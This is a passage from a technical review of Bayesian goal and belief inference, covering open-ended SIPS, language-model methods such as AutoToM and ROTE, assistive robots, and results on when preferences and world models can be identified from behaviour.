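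More inner samples reduce the bias but require more computation. When the observer applies a smooth function such as the Boltzmann rule to an inner estimate, Rainforth and colleagues' results imply that cutting the typical error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many samples instead of the usual 100, even if the observer splits them optimally between the inner and outer levels. If the agent also simulates another agent by sampling, it takes about 10,000 times as many.

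The observer can avoid most of this extra computation when there are only a few hypotheses. With ten goals and one known set of beliefs, for example, it can run one large simulation per goal and reuse it, instead of running a new small one each time the goal comes up. Rainforth and colleagues prove that the error then falls as fast as in ordinary sampling. The observer can't rely on reuse when each sampled hypothesis contains a different set of beliefs, because the same set may never come up again.

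The observer's one-world estimate of 0.55 can also be the correct likelihood, depending on how the agent plans. The exact answer of 0.90 assumes that the agent weighs both states of the door before it acts. An agent with a very small planning budget might imagine only one state and plan for that, so it would go left 55 per cent of the time. To simulate an agent that plans by sampling, the observer should draw as many worlds per plan as the agent does, and drawing more would make the inference worse.

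## Producing hypotheses that cannot be listed in advance

A particle filter can assign probability only to the goals its particles include. If an agent wants one of three gems, the observer can list all the goals, but someone in a kitchen might be making any of too many dishes to list. If the observer has not thought of the right dish, it divides all the probability among wrong ones. People seldom seem to have this problem. When a friend gets up from the couch and walks to the kitchen, they immediately think of a snack or a cup of tea, and they find the snack more likely when the friend opens the fridge. To work this way, an observer has to produce plausible goals while it watches.

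### Completing a goal from the parts already achieved

In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extended SIPS to such open-ended settings. Their method works because the parts of a goal tend to occur together. Someone who has boiled a kettle may be about to add tea, and someone who has stacked an n on a g may be spelling "song". An observer who knows these patterns can guess a few complete goals from one part without searching through all the possible ones. In Block Words, the observer uses a statistical model of which letters tend to follow which in English. Completing a fragment with this model takes about the same time however many words there are.

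The observer first considers the tower the agent just added to. If it doesn't look like part of a word, the agent may have moved the last block only to reach one underneath, so the observer tries to make a word with a block that the move uncovered. If that fails too, it picks another tower at random, favouring those that look like parts of words, and completes it.

After each action, the observer takes these steps:

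1. Propose N new goals by completing fragments.
2. For each new goal g, simulate an agent that has had this goal from the start, and calculate the probability of all the actions so far.
3. Give the new goal the weight P(g) × P(actions | g) / Q(g), where Q(g) is the probability of proposing it.
4. Multiply the weight of each older goal by the probability of the latest action.
5. Resample the whole collection down to N particles and merge copies of the same goal.

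Dividing by Q(g) corrects for how often the observer proposes each goal, as in ordinary importance sampling. The simulated agent has a limited planning budget, as in the fixed-goal version of SIPS, but its search is deterministic and it chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule. Each particle therefore has to include only a goal, not a randomly drawn plan.

### Why "pink" drops out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that puts an i on top of "nk". The observer completes "ink" to "pink". The agent then puts a t on top of the p. This is evidence against "pink", because an agent spelling that word would have moved the p onto the i, and the t now has to come off before the p can be moved. An observer that only completed fragments would still propose "pink", since the letters "ink" are still there.

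Suppose the t had been on an s, so that the agent might be moving it to reach the s and spell "sink". Lifting a block and putting one down each cost one unit, and β = 1. To keep the example small, suppose the agent first chooses between lifting the t and lifting the p, and then between putting the t on the p and on the table.

| Goal | Probability of lifting the t | Probability of putting it on the p | Likelihood |
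|---|---|---|---|
| pink | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| sink | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

If the goal is "pink", lifting the t adds two units to the plan's cost, and putting it on the p adds two more. If the goal is "sink", the agent has to move the t anyway, and it makes no difference where the t goes. The two actions are therefore about 31 times as probable for "sink" as for "pink". If "sink" is not yet among the observer's hypotheses, the observer can add it at this point, because "tp" doesn't look like part of a word and moving the t has uncovered the s. "Pink" now has a very low weight and will probably disappear at the next resampling.

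### What people guessed in Block Words

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method with 100 people recruited online, using 16 Block Words scenarios. Earlier versions of the task had offered 5 to 20 possible words. In this version, participants knew only that the word was English and had three to eight letters, and the blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario. Each participant watched eight scenarios and could type in new guesses or delete old ones whenever the animation paused. A correct guess earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, which discouraged long lists. The researchers excluded 36 of the 800 sets of responses because the participant never changed their guesses, and another 139 because they added guesses but never removed any.

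If a participant had n guesses on the list, each guess got a probability of 1/n. The researchers measured the overlap between people and a model by taking the smaller and the larger of their two probabilities for each word, then dividing the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones. If people are evenly split between "pink" and "sink" and the model is certain of "sink", the overlap is 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33.

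| Method | Overlap with people | Average probability of the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 particles | 0.35 | 0.177 | 0.08 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 50 particles | 0.34 | 0.178 | 0.95 |
| Exact inference over all words | 0.31 | 0.153 | 7.31 |
| Completing fragments only | 0.30–0.32 | 0.139–0.147 | 0.003 or less |

Open-ended SIPS had an overlap of 0.33 to 0.36 with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 particles. Two random halves of the participants had an overlap of 0.44 with each other, so no model could be expected to do much better. The advantage over exact inference is small, and the researchers had chosen the proposal method and other settings to maximise the overlap. The advantage over completing fragments is more convincing in the scenarios designed to make some completions irrational, where people and open-ended SIPS were both considerably more accurate than the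 method that only completed fragments. In one of these scenarios, the agent put an m on an f at the tenth step. People and both planning methods then rated "take" as more likely than "make" or "fake", but the fragment-completing method did not.

Open-ended SIPS, a sampling method, could be more accurate than exact inference because exact inference is exact only for the assumed prior and planner, and neither describes how the researchers chose their words. With few particles, open-ended SIPS favours words that complete a visible fragment, which probably helped because agents in this task usually build such fragments. The difference in accuracy is also uncertain, because in a separate comparison of proposal methods, open-ended SIPS with two particles gave the true word an average probability of only 0.153, the same as exact inference.

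A single run can also be unreliable. With two particles, the probability of the true word had a standard deviation of 0.218 across runs, which is larger than its average. With 50 particles, the standard deviation fell to 0.049, but the average hardly improved. A more careful planner, which used A* search and replanned after every action, raised the average to about 0.20, but took up to five seconds per action with 50 particles. Exact inference with this planner took 38 seconds per action and reached 0.186.

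Proposal quality mattered most when there were few particles. When the observer completed a randomly chosen tower instead of a recently changed one, the average probability of the true word was 0.115 with 2 particles and 0.160 with 50. Without inverse planning to filter these proposals, this probability stayed at about 0.07 regardless of how many the observer drew.

### Misleading starts and rare words

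In some scenarios, the first letters the agent moved formed a plausible fragment of the wrong word, but the agent was only moving them to reach other blocks. In one case, people and open-ended SIPS with two particles both still gave high probabilities to "atom" and "custom" at the eighth step, because they kept guesses from the early moves. Exact inference was much less certain after the first few moves. The method that only completes fragments made the opposite error of following whatever the agent had touched last, since it does not store earlier guesses.

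With more particles, open-ended SIPS recovered from misleading starts more easily than people did, because it proposes many new words after every action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people look for new hypotheses only at some moments and may also forget earlier actions.

Rare words caused a different problem. In one scenario the goal was "chump", and the researchers arranged the moves so that "jump" and "hump" seemed likely. Most people did not think of "chump" until the twelfth and last step, and open-ended SIPS with two particles did not propose it until then either. Exact inference included every word from the start, so it gave "chump" a substantial probability by the tenth step despite the word's low prior probability.

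Suppose each proposal has a 1 per cent chance of being the true word. An observer with 2 particles makes 24 proposals over 12 actions and has a 21 per cent chance of finding the word. With 50 particles, it makes 600 and almost certainly finds the word. Even then, it may find the word too late to be useful, or lose it in resampling.

### Helping someone control a robot arm

In shared autonomy, a person steers a machine, and the machine helps once it has inferred what the person wants. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible goals of someone steering a robot arm with a joystick as particles, each made up of an action and an object, such as "open the oven". Most earlier shared-autonomy systems had a fixed list of goals.

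New goals come from a language model. It receives a written description of the scene and a history of the goals the person has completed or rejected, and several copies suggest goals independently. The robot groups suggestions that mean the same thing and estimates how much of the language model's range it has covered:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals suggested exactly once) / (total number of suggestions)

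This is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the robot already has the next suggestion. If 40 suggestions include two goals that came up only once, the coverage is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, and the robot stops. It then drops the goals that came up only once and gives the others initial weights proportional to how often they came up. The list is longer for a varied scene and shorter when only a few next steps are likely, such as after someone opens the oven.

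The person's joystick movements then change the weights. For each goal, the robot works out which way it would move the arm, and multiplies the weight by

exp(β × (alignment + 1))

The alignment is 1 if the person pushes in exactly that direction, 0 at a right angle to it and −1 in the opposite direction. With β = 1, these three cases give 7.4, 2.7 and 1. The robot uses short programs, also written by a language model, that describe how to carry out each task, so it doesn't need to plan a complete route for every goal. If it has no program for a task, it assumes a straight line to the object.

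Several safeguards limit the damage from a wrong inference. No goal can have a weight above 0.95. The robot helps only when a goal's weight exceeds 0.8, and the robot's movement then makes up 10 per cent of the combined command. If the person's movements point away from what every listed goal would require, the robot stops helping and the language model suggests new goals.

Fu and colleagues had 12 people use the system for household tasks on a table, which the robot did not know in advance. In two scenes, where the robot started with suitable programs, people succeeded more often and finished sooner than with two rival systems, even though users told one of those, SAPS, their goal aloud. In a third scene the robot started with no programs and learned from the person's movements. By the third attempt everyone succeeded within the 90-second limit, compared with about 67 per cent for SAPS.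 That comparison is not quite fair, because users repeated the third scene only with the new system. Eleven of the 12 preferred the new system overall.

People were no faster or more successful with the system than when steering the arm without help, but they spent less time using the joystick. The study also doesn't separate the benefit of proposing new goals from that of the system's other features. CASPER, the other baseline, also used a language model to infer goals, but it committed to one goal at a time and took over the whole task. Users complained that it kept interrupting them with wrong guesses.

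Another way to deal with an incomplete list is to ask. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a kitchen robot that uses a language model to add and remove possible dishes as a person cooks and talks. It asks a question when its uncertainty exceeds the cost of interrupting:

−Σ_g P(g) ln P(g) > cost × ln(number of goals)

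With four possible dishes and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the left side is 0.94 and ln 4 is 1.39, so the robot asks a question when the penalty for asking is below 0.94/1.39, or about 0.68. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls. To choose between fruit oatmeal and a parfait, the robot might ask whether the person wants something warm or chilled. The answer can also help when the right dish is not on the list, because the language model uses it when it next suggests dishes. In cooking tests, the method made significantly fewer mistakes than versions that used only speech or only actions.

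### Language models that propose and score

A language model can propose hypotheses, estimate how well they explain the agent's behaviour, or do both. If its proposals are poor but sometimes include the true goal, the observer needs more samples and can use importance weights to correct for how often each goal was proposed. If its likelihood estimates are wrong, however, more samples only bring the observer closer to the wrong posterior.

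AutoToM, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model both to propose hypotheses and to estimate probabilities. Given a story and a question about what someone in it wants or believes, the model suggests a small set of possible values for each unknown, such as the person's goal, what they saw and what they believed. It then estimates each factor in Bayes' rule separately, for example the probability of an action given a belief and a goal. AutoToM discards values that seem very improbable, then combines the factors to answer the question.

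AutoToM also decides which unknowns to include. It starts with as few as possible and looks only at the last step of the story. It then scores the resulting model of the agent:

score = −(uncertainty about the answer) − (cost of the unknowns included)

If a model's score is too low, AutoToM tries adding unknowns, then earlier steps. In one story, Kavya, a florist, sees a batch of fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins to arrange them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model includes what she saw and believes but not what she did, and it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Its uncertainty is ln 2 = 0.693 and its complexity penalty is 0.04, so its score is −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM then adds her action and goal, which matter because a florist who wanted a beautiful bouquet would not use roses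 she knew to be damaged.

The score measures AutoToM's confidence rather than its accuracy, so an extra unknown that makes it certain of a wrong answer improves the score as much as one that makes it certain of the right answer. The threshold is also lenient for questions with two possible answers, where a model with a penalty of 0.04 would pass once one answer had a probability of about 0.64.

Even so, AutoToM was right 80.9 per cent of the time across five sets of test questions, while GPT-4o, the language model it used, was right 63.4 per cent of the time on its own. With models that the researchers had specified by hand, accuracy was 82.7 per cent. The improvement over GPT-4o was largest for questions about people searching for objects in a home, where accuracy rose from 44.0 to 75.5 per cent. Including every step of the story by default reduced accuracy, probably because irrelevant events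 affected the language model's output. Without the step that discards improbable values, accuracy changed little, but the program used 53 per cent more text. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes suggests irrelevant hypotheses, leaves out relevant unknowns and misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar.

### Using a language model only for likelihoods

In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), each question supplies the combinations of goal and belief to compare, so there is no proposal step. A language model estimates how probable each of the person's actions is under each combination. The method multiplies these estimates across the steps, together with the probabilities of the changes in belief, and picks the combination with the larger product.

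The largest language models know a lot about homes and people, but training them for a special task takes a great deal of computation. The researchers therefore trained a small model to predict actions in a simulated apartment, and used it to correct a large one:

corrected probability ∝ large model × (small model after training / small model before training)

Suppose the large model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to opening the cabinet and opening the fridge. Training has changed the small model's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 for the cabinet and from 0.7 to 0.4 for the fridge. The corrected probabilities are then about 0.78 for the cabinet and 0.22 for the fridge.

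The test consisted of 600 questions on 134 videos of people looking for objects in a home. The method answered 81.3 per cent correctly, compared with 76.7 per cent for the best earlier method and 93.0 per cent for people. With the uncorrected large model supplying the likelihoods, it answered 69.4 per cent correctly. On one type of question about goals, that version scored only 21 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers, so its errors must have systematically favoured the wrong goal. The correction raised this score to about 76 per cent. Accuracy stayed around 80 per cent when the researchers moved the stories to settings such as a medieval castle and outer space, although the underlying task was the same.

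### Writing programs that behave like the agent

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose ROTE, a method in which each hypothesis is a short program that chooses actions as the agent might. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows routines, so an observer can often predict what someone will do at a crossing without knowing where that person is going. A language model reads the agent's past actions and writes 30 possible programs in Python.

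ROTE assumes that the agent follows the program at each step with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes one of the other actions at random. With six actions and ε = 0.1, the action the program predicted has a likelihood of 0.9, and each other action has 0.02. Each wrong prediction therefore divides a program's weight by 45 relative to a program that was right. The prior is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text, which tends to favour short programs. ROTE replaces programs that fit badly with new ones, as in rejuvenation, and averages the predictions of the rest.

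Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on agents moving around a grid with coloured blocks, and on simulated household assistants. The table shows the best accuracy each method achieved with any of three small language models. The methods had to predict about ten actions ahead on the grid, but only the next action in the household.

| Agent | ROTE | Asking the language model directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
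| Scripted agents on the grid | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People on the grid | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household assistants | 54% | 33% | 5% |

AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models, which suggests that it barely worked with models this small and that the comparison is weak evidence about inverse planning in general. A separate group of 25 people also predicted what others would do next on the grid. ROTE was about as accurate as they were, though it did better on repetitive routines and worse when the agent had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

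When there were few programs, replacing bad ones gave better early predictions than ordinary importance sampling. The benefit shrank as the number of programs grew, apparently because the language model's first suggestions were already varied enough. Writing the programs takes time, but running them takes very little, so ROTE predicts many steps ahead much faster than the other language-model methods. The same programs could also predict an agent's behaviour in a new layout, though less accurately.

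These experiments measured how well ROTE predicts actions, not whether it identifies goals. A program that moves the agent clockwise around the walls predicts a patrol perfectly without representing the patrol's purpose. In one example, the language model described a patrolling agent as exploring more or less at random. An observer who wants to know the agent's goal would still have to infer it from the program.

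### Training a network to output beliefs and goals

A neural network can learn to estimate an agent's beliefs, preferences and goals directly from its path, without proposing hypotheses or simulating a planner for each one. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on 2,040 simulated walks around a map with 24 destinations. The agents believed that up to five destinations were closed, although all were open. From an agent's earlier walks, the network estimates which destinations the agent likes and which it believes are open. It combines these estimates with the agent's current path to predict where the agent is going.

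The researchers compared the network with a form of Bayesian inverse planning that took its prior from each agent's past visits and modeled the agent's steps with a Boltzmann rule.

| | Network | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar agents, half the path | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| New agents, half the path | 36.1% | 40.4% |
| Familiar agents, full path | 55.6% | 93.1% |

Halfway along the path, the network was slightly ahead of inverse planning for familiar agents but behind it for new ones. By the end, inverse planning could use the fact that the agent had nearly always taken a short route to its current position. The network averaged information over the whole path, which diluted the information from the final position. The comparison also favours inverse planning because its assumptions about movement closely matched the simulator.

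The network's estimates of beliefs were weak. In 76.1 per cent of cases, it correctly judged whether the agent believed a destination was open. Always answering "open" would have been right at least 79 per cent of the time, because agents believed that at most five of the 24 destinations were closed. The network detected some false beliefs, which that rule never would. But removing the part that estimates beliefs changed the accuracy of its goal predictions by less than one percentage point.

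Separate outputs let a researcher change one and see how the prediction responds. When Doering and colleagues replaced an agent's estimated preferences with a liking for places to eat, the predicted destination shifted towards such places. Marking the likely destination as closed had a much smaller effect, lowering its probability by about two percentage points. Training also requires examples labelled with the agent's real beliefs and preferences, and such labels exist only in simulations. Because the network has one output for each of the 24 destinations, it cannot predict any others.

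### When the right goal is missing

Language models can suggest goals that no programmer listed, but they can also miss the right one. If the observer then divides the weights by their total, the resulting probabilities don't show that the right goal is missing. For example, if the right word is "chump" but the list contains only "jump" and "hump", the two wrong words share a probability of 1, however badly they explain the agent's actions.

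The weights before this division are more informative. The observer can compare the listed goals with an extra hypothesis, "none of these", under which the agent picks actions at random. Suppose there are six possible actions, and each observed action has a probability of 0.05 under every listed goal and 1/6 under "none of these". After five actions, the behaviour is about 400 times as likely under "none of these" as under any listed goal. Even with a prior probability of only 0.01, "none of these" then has a posterior probability of about 0.8, and the observer knows to look for new goals. Fu and colleagues' rule of stopping when the person moves against every listed goal is a simpler test of the same kind. Neither test works if a wrong goal explains the behaviour well, as "jump" did for most of the agent's moves.

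A coverage of 0.95 means that the language model produces few new suggestions, not that the person's goal has a 95 per cent chance of being on the list. If someone wants to use the oven tray to prop a door open and the language model never suggests this, coverage can be high while the true goal is assigned a probability of zero.

### Scores that are not likelihoods

Bayes' rule uses the probability of the actions given the goal. If an observer asks a language model to score how well a goal fits the actions, the score may instead reflect the probability of the goal given the actions, which already includes the prior. Suppose tea has a prior probability of 0.9 and coffee 0.1, and the agent fills a kettle, which is equally probable under either goal. The correct posterior for tea is 0.9. If the language model scores tea at 0.9 and coffee at 0.1, and the observer treats these scores as likelihoods,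 the posterior for tea rises to 0.988. A second uninformative action scored the same way would raise it to 0.999.

AutoToM and the method of Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues avoid this mistake by estimating the probability of each action given a goal and a belief. But these estimates can still be wrong, and small errors multiply across actions. The people in the household videos took about 36 actions each. If a language model overestimated the probability of every action under the wrong goal by 20 per cent relative to the right one, the combined error would favour the wrong goal by a factor of about 700.

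Scores can also be too uniform. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a block-stacking problem in which the language model gave every goal the same likelihood score after the agent's first move. Equal scores leave the prior unchanged, which is correct only if the move was equally probable under every goal. In another problem, the language model narrowed 21 possible goals to 8 and still got the answer wrong. An observer can check such scores by using a planner to calculate how many steps the move adds to reaching each goal, if the observer can describe the goals and the effects of actions precisely enough to plan with them.

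## What behaviour cannot settle

An observer who is still unsure of an agent's goal may need more computation or different evidence. In the building with 20 doors, if the agent's route revealed all 20 beliefs, the observer could infer them with enough draws. But more computation does not help when two hypotheses make every observed action equally probable.

The coffee and tea example becomes such a case if the observer has no idea which side the agent thinks the coffee is on. Both world models then have a prior probability of 0.5, and the agent walks left.

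| Goal | Agent believes coffee is on the | Prior | Probability of walking left | Joint posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | left | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Coffee | right | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Tea | left | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Tea | right | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The probability of coffee is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, the same as before the walk. An observer who samples hypotheses might get 0.44 from a hundred draws, but a million draws will only bring the estimate closer to 0.50. Repeating the walk doesn't help either, as long as the agent keeps the same goal and belief. After ten walks to the left, the first and last rows have almost all the probability and are still equal. The observer has learned that the agent believes its drink is on the left, but not which drink that is.

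The goal is then not identifiable, because even unlimited observations of this kind would not single out one hypothesis. An uneven prior still produces a definite answer, such as the earlier limit of 0.80, but that number comes from the prior, not the walks.

### Splitting behaviour into preferences and a planner

The same problem arises when the observer doesn't know how the agent plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that the observer knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, so it would learn nothing from watching further. Its remaining task is to split the agent's policy into a reward function and a planner, which here means any rule that turns a reward function into a policy.

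They prove that every reward function fits. The proof takes one line, because some planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. If an agent can see both drinks and always walks left to the coffee, all of these splits explain what it does:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Coffee | Takes the best action for what it wants |
| To avoid coffee | Takes the worst action for what it wants |
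| Nothing | Walks left whatever it wants |
| To walk left | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

The first explanation seems simpler than its rivals, and scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Applying the planner to the reward function in any split that fits reproduces the policy, so the split's shortest program can't be much shorter than the policy's. The last two splits in the table need only the policy's program and a few extra instructions, so they are always among the simplest. The second split adds a minus sign to both the reward function and the planner of the first, so its shortest program is about the same length.

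They also argue that a sensible account of a person's preferences and biases is longer than these degenerate ones. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the strength of each such bias in every situation. It would also have to include answers to questions people disagree about, such as which choices in a gambling puzzle are rational.

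The argument depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and someone could design a language in which the sensible split has the shortest program. The theorem covers only languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so a gap of only ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, but which split benefits from a gap that small depends on the language. The claim that the sensible split needs a longer program is a conjecture supported by examples. The problem of the reversed split doesn't depend on that conjecture. That split is also the most damaging rival, because a machine that acted on it would work against everything the agent wants.

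Varied behaviour does not rule out every degenerate split either. If someone moves the coffee, "walks left" fails, while "wants coffee and plans well" still works. The shortest program for the agent's behaviour in many rooms may contain a search for coffee, but an observer could call that whole program the planner and say that the agent wants nothing. Simplicity can favour a particular computation without determining which part of it is the preference.

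### Assumptions about planners

The models in earlier sections avoid this result because they never allow every possible planner. Under the Boltzmann rule, only the product of β and the cost affects the agent's choices, so changing the sign of both leaves the behaviour the same. Requiring β to be positive rules out the version with both signs reversed. The observer doesn't have to be certain that β is positive. Suppose the observer knows that the agent believes coffee is on the left, and assigns probability 0.99 to β being 1.1 and 0.01 to it being −1.1. One walk to the left still raises the probability that the agent wants coffee to 0.89. If both signs were equally probable, it would stay at 0.50.

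Assuming a planner with a limited budget rules out other degenerate splits. Its search favours states that seem close to the goal, so the goal always has some influence on it. An observer can infer the budget from behaviour, as Jacob and colleagues did, but must assume from the start that the search is directed at the goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they define what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The two hope that a few of these assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient. In their view, people must already share some, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Such assumptions might come from the theory that people make the best use of limited computation in the environments they evolved in. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this theory is extremely difficult to apply and that it equates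 people's goals with evolution's.

The argument therefore rules out any method of inferring preferences that assumes nothing about how the agent plans. It is a much weaker objection to inverse planning, which makes such assumptions explicit and can tolerate some error in them, as the tests with mismatched planners showed. But the conclusions of inverse planning always depend on those assumptions, which behaviour alone cannot confirm.

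### Which predictions survive the ambiguity

Even an observer who knows the planner and the world model usually can't identify the rewards. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, which means inferring preferences from a series of choices that affect one another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economists' methods with those of machine learning. Both fields often arrive at the same formula, a version of the Boltzmann rule, but interpret it differently.

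| | Dynamic discrete choice | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Why choices look random | The agent responds to things the observer cannot see | The agent makes errors, or the model rewards it for varying its actions |
| What the agent believes | Usually the truth about what its actions do | Usually the same, often without saying so |
| How to choose among rewards that fit | Fix some rewards in advance or use a formula with few parameters | Apply a rule, such as assuming as little as possible beyond the data |
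| Main purpose | Predicting the effects of new policies | Training machines from demonstrations |

Inferring rewards from behaviour requires an extra assumption because there are more unknown rewards than independent action probabilities. With 100 states and four actions, for example, there are 400 rewards to find. The four action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so even perfect knowledge of the agent's behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers. Economists often supply the missing information by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In a study of serialised fiction, readers could always stop reading, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero. If the assumed rewards are wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but gets the other rewards wrong.

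With no anchor, all rewards of the following form produce the same behaviour:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Here r is the true reward function and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. As before, γ discounts later rewards. The function h can assign any number to each state. The agent receives that number as extra reward on entering the state and loses it on leaving, so h never changes which plan is best.

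Suppose γ = 0.9, and h is 10 for a café and zero everywhere else. Stepping into the café then adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 10, or 9 when discounted to the time of the first step. The two amounts cancel, so an observer cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether the true rewards include them.

The added and subtracted rewards no longer cancel if the environment changes. For example, building work might divert the left-hand path so that it leads to a park. The altered rewards still give 9 for stepping left, but the agent never enters the café, where the amount added for that step would be subtracted. An observer using these rewards could predict that the agent will keep walking left even though it has no reason to.

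An extreme case is to set the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. This fits any behaviour perfectly, but it makes the expected value of every future state zero, so it predicts that the agent will behave the same way whatever its actions lead to. For example, it predicts that an agent that goes left for coffee 90 per cent of the time will go left just as often after watching someone move the coffee to the right.

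Other predictions don't depend on h. If a toll lowers the reward for going left by 2 and doesn't change the effects of any action, subtracting 2 from either r or r_h gives the same new behaviour. The size of the change must be known, though. Halving the reward for going left would reduce it by different amounts under r and r_h, so the predictions could differ.

With suitable assumptions, such models can predict well. Rawat and Rust report two cases in which researchers fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and then accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. They add that little work has adapted either field's methods to agents that plan imperfectly, or tried to tell whether poor choices come from poor planning or mistaken beliefs.

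Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is obvious. A study of professional tennis assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred how they believe the direction of a serve affects their chances. It concluded that distorted beliefs explain some of the servers' poor choices.

### Recovering a world model from known goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result about recovering a world model from an agent's behaviour when the agent's goals are known.

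The theorem has three conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. The probabilities of what each action does never change.
- The agent sees the full state and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to n stages, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

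If P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, an observer who can see what the agent does for each goal can estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose the stiff door from the earlier example opens on 80 per cent of pushes. The observer gives the agent a goal with two options: in ten pushes, have the door open at most k times, or have it open more than k times. Each option requires a different first action, so the agent's first action shows which one it is aiming for. When k is 7, the better option is "more than 7", with a probability of 0.68. When k is 8, the better option is "at most 8", with a probability of 0.62. The value of k at which the agent switches options therefore estimates how many times the door opens in ten pushes.

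For the door, with δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.19 when n = 11, 0.06 when n = 101 and 0.02 when n = 1,001. Long goals matter more than a high success rate. With n = 1,001, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent still reveals the probability to within 0.06. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover these probabilities from the policy of an agent that is good only at reaching goals in a single step.

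They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Even so, the average error was low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer is told the goals, and an agent that is competent at all of them cannot have a planner that ignores its goal. The observer also needs to see what the agent would do for many unusual goals, which is feasible with a program that accepts instructions but not with a stranger crossing a campus.

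The theorem shows that a competent agent's policy contains accurate information about the environment, but it does not recover the agent's false beliefs. To recover the agent's own beliefs, Richens and colleagues replace the third condition with the assumption that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own world model. The same method then returns that model, with the same error bound.

### Agents that are random or competent only in places

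*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random. The extension requires δ below 1/2, because an agent that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. With 100 pushes and δ = 0.2, the new bound for the stiff door is about 0.07.

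A second result uses much simpler goals. The observer asks the agent to choose between having the door open r times in a row and having it stay shut s times in a row. An optimal agent prefers seven openings in a row (probability 0.210) to a single failure (0.200), but prefers the single failure to eight openings (0.168). From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.797 and 0.812. In general, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

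Cifuentes also extends the result for random agents to environments that the agent can't fully see. The goals refer to the true state, so an agent might achieve one without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent could be optimal without knowing how the hidden states work.

The assumption of competence at every goal is a more serious problem. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal will fall below any fixed success rate on some long enough goal. The paper therefore tests one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. For the stiff door, with n = 100 and δ = 0.1, its bound is 0.026, compared with 0.060 under the original theorem. The observer must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of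 it, so they can use the test to check where an agent's behaviour reflects accurate knowledge, but not to explore an unfamiliar environment.

In a 625-cell maze, the simulated agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were at transitions that had passed the test. But it often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch a pen and reach some paper at transitions that had failed the test.

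Lu and colleagues also prove a limit on inferring beliefs, similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's limit on inferring preferences. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, there is always a false world model under which the same behaviour would be nearly optimal. An observer who assumes that the agent is competent will therefore attribute its planning errors to strange beliefs. A prior that favours accurate beliefs, such as Wei and colleagues' λ, makes such explanations less probable, but behaviour alone does not rule them out.

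### Predicting an agent in a new environment

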